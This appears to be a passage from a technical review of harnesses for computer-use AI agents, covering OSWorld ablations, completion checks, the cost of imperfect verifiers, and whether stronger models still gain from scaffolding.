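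During the task, the harness keeps the last three screenshots and repeats the briefing before every model call. It counts the remaining actions and the unsaved edits in each window, and reminds the model to save after six edits. If the same desktop action fails in the same way three times, the harness advises the model to change its approach. After six failures, it blocks that action.

The harness also sends each click or keystroke to a named window, but only if it can bring that window to the front. It then reports whether the action went through and returns a new screenshot of the window. The model has to decide whether the action had the right effect.

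None of this would prevent the model from stopping early in the price task, because the run ends whenever the model replies without calling a tool. The repeated briefing would only mention the other apps again.

The system scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, while the same model scored 83.4% in Anthropic's own agent. The openJiuwen team also tested the effect of removing each mechanism on tasks where they expected it to matter. Scores can include partial credit.

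| Mechanism removed | Tasks | Full score | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection before starting | 50 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| State tracking, with only the latest screenshot kept | 93 | 83.2 | 77.1 |
| State tracking, with every screenshot kept | 93 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
| Reports after each action | 49 | 49.0 | 47.0 |

The effect is clearest on the 93 tasks that involve several apps, where removing the tracking and changing the number of screenshots lowered the score from 89.5% to between 83% and 84%. Anthropic's agent scored 76.8% on these tasks, so the rest of the harness accounts for about half of the 12.7-point gap. Removing the reports lowered the score by two points, but this isn't evidence that they affect accuracy, since neither failure came from a missing report and each version ran only once.

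On 26 image-editing tasks, the reports reduced the number of model calls from 513 to 331 and the estimated cost from $48 to $31. Without them, the model didn't automatically receive a picture after each action and had to request one.

The 10-point overall gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. Both systems had a limit of 100 steps, but openJiuwen counts only GUI actions, so its agent could read files and run shell commands without using any steps. Its prompt also contains about two dozen working rules, most of them written after the developers saw a failure. Two of the three tasks that the agent failed without the inspection depended on conventions in the notes, for example that "the current directory" means the one open in the terminal. If the developers learned such conventions from OSWorld's tasks, part of the gain comes from tuning to the benchmark.

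### Subtask boundaries and completion checks

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested subtasks and a final check separately and together, with the same model throughout. Its 104 everyday tasks involve research and editing files through software tools, so the results may not carry over to operating apps on a screen.

The harness splits a request into at most six subtasks. When a subtask ends, only its answer and files pass to the next, which keeps the context short but loses anything the answer leaves out. After the last subtask, a verifier compares the result with the original request and can trigger a repair.

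| Version | Score | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 |

The final check raised the score as much as the subtasks did, in much less time, but luck probably explains some of that gain. With the check alone, the number of tasks that scored zero fell from nine to two. Only about four tasks went through a repair, so at least three of the seven improvements must have come from running the model again. On 17 tasks, the full system also did worse than the version with only a final check.

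*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) enforces a completion check on desktop GUI tasks. The agent lists what must be visible when the task is done. Once it judges that every item is visible, a separate call to the same model checks against the original request for anything missing. The run can end as complete only if both checks pass. In the price task, this would probably catch an agent that stopped after Meituan, if either the list or the second check included the other two apps.

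With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system completed 71.7% of OSWorld tasks with the list and the second reading and 68.8% without them, a difference of about ten tasks. Adding both to CoAct-1 raised its success rate on a subset of the tasks by 3.8 points. These are the most direct tests of an enforced check on GUI tasks, and they suggest a modest benefit. A separate mechanism that forces the agent out of repeated actions made no difference to Sonnet's score.

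### The effect of an imperfect checker

A checker can miss an error or reject correct work, and over a long task it has many chances to do both. Suppose the agent gets a step right with probability *p*. The checker misses a share *m* of the errors and rejects a share *f* of the correct steps. Suppose also that the agent repairs every error the checker catches, and that a share *h* of the false alarms does lasting damage, such as sending a message twice. The chance that a step ends up right is then

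*s* = *p*(1 − *fh*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*),

and a task of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ.

In *SCALECUA* (2026), human reviewers compared their own judgement of 100 runs on OSWorld's applications with that of automatically generated checking scripts. The scripts accepted 9 failed runs and rejected 13 successful ones. If 82 of the runs succeeded, as the accompanying figures suggest, the scripts accepted half of the failed runs and rejected 16% of the successful ones. The scripts judged whole runs, so these rates are only illustrative for single steps.

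| Task | No checker | No false alarm does damage | One in ten does | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 steps at 95% reliability | 51% | 72% | 59% | 25% |
| 13 steps at 99% reliability | 88% | 94% | 76% | 32% |
| 50 steps at 99% reliability | 61% | 78% | 35% | 1% |

Even this poor checker helps if the agent can harmlessly repeat a step, but it can be worse than no checker if false alarms do damage. It breaks even when (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) equals *pfh*. For an agent with 95% reliability per step, this means about one false alarm in six does damage, and for one with 99% reliability, about one in 32. The same checker may therefore help a weak agent but hurt a strong one, because a strong agent makes fewer errors to catch and takes more correct steps that the checker could reject.

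A more accurate checker can still help when a larger share of its false alarms do damage. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether single subgoals in OSWorld-Pro were complete with 94% accuracy. If it were equally likely to pass an incomplete subgoal and to fail a complete one, an agent with 99% reliability would still benefit from its checks as long as fewer than about one false alarm in six did damage. But steps are often harder to judge than outcomes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), verifiers agreed less well with people about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

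Code that reads the app's data can catch errors that don't show in a screenshot. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a run in which the agent recorded three video clips when the user had asked for one. Two other judges passed the run, but a verifier that checked the stored files found the extra clips. Coded checks can also reject successful runs. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators found 37 and 35 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had rejected, and no failed runs that the scripts had accepted. In one rejected run, the agent had correctly named a photo of Mount Hua "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the list of accepted names.

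Based on these figures, checking before actions that the agent can't undo, and once at the end, seems better than checking every step. Checking stored data also seems better than checking the screen where the app allows it, but on a phone the agent often has only the screen.

### Whether stronger models still need enforcement

If stronger models can plan and check their own work, frameworks should add less to their scores. The official OSWorld-Verified results that Yutori reproduces include several models run without a framework, so they can be compared with frameworks under the same nominal step limit. Pointer Agent, in the fourth row, is a commercial framework from Pointer.

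| Model | Step limit | Alone | Framework | In the framework | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50 | 17.2% | Jedi-7B, a grounder | 50.6% | +33.4 |
| o3 | 50 | 17.2% | Agentic Lybic | 57.1% | +39.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% | VLAA-GUI | 71.7% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% | Pointer Agent | 81.5% | +9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 83.4% | openJiuwen | 93.5% | +10.1 |

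The gains are smaller for the newer models, mostly because o3 needed a grounder and they don't. Still, openJiuwen removed about 60% of Claude Opus 5's failures. Sonnet 4.6 did no better in VLAA-GUI than alone, even though it did worse in VLAA-GUI without the completion check. The check may partly make up for problems that the rest of the framework introduces.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of enforcement, because all the frameworks in the table except Jedi-7B can run code, while the official results list the models on their own as working without code. A script can do in one action what takes dozens of clicks, so some or all of the gains for Sonnet and Opus may come from code. Most OSWorld tasks are also short, so the table provides little evidence about tasks of several hundred steps, where enforcement should be most useful.

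New models also overtake older models that run in frameworks. Pointer Agent reached 83.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026, and by August Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without a framework. A developer who spends months on a framework may gain only a few months' lead, unless the framework also improves the next model's results.

Some kinds of enforcement will probably stay useful longer than others. A better model may no longer need code that reminds it to use the second and third apps in a task. But it still can't tell from a screenshot taken before a click whether the click reached the right window, so a harness that reports this saves it from having to check.

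*Harness-Zero* (2026) compared a model that reviews every step with a harness written in ordinary code, though not on GUI tasks. The same model served as both worker and reviewer. Compared with the code harness, the reviewer raised the score by 1 point with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered it by 12 points with the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where it replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed. A weak model makes the most errors, but it is also the worst at correcting them when it reviews its own work. Runs with the reviewer took about 2.4 times as long as runs with a simple agent.

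*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested models of up to 4.7 billion parameters and describes their typical failure as a run that ends normally but produces nothing. Small models may therefore need enforcement that relies less on their own judgement. For example, code can detect an empty folder without asking the model whether it has finished.

It is still unclear whether the strongest models will eventually do without scaffolding. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) suggests that a capable enough model could work out useful procedures for itself, but agents specialised for a task kept an advantage in its tests. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to learn to do the whole process in one go. On modular arithmetic, however, a model trained to reason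 at greater length matched and then overtook one that reasoned briefly with a verifier-guided search. Longer reasoning may replace some of what a harness does, but the model then does the extra computation itself.
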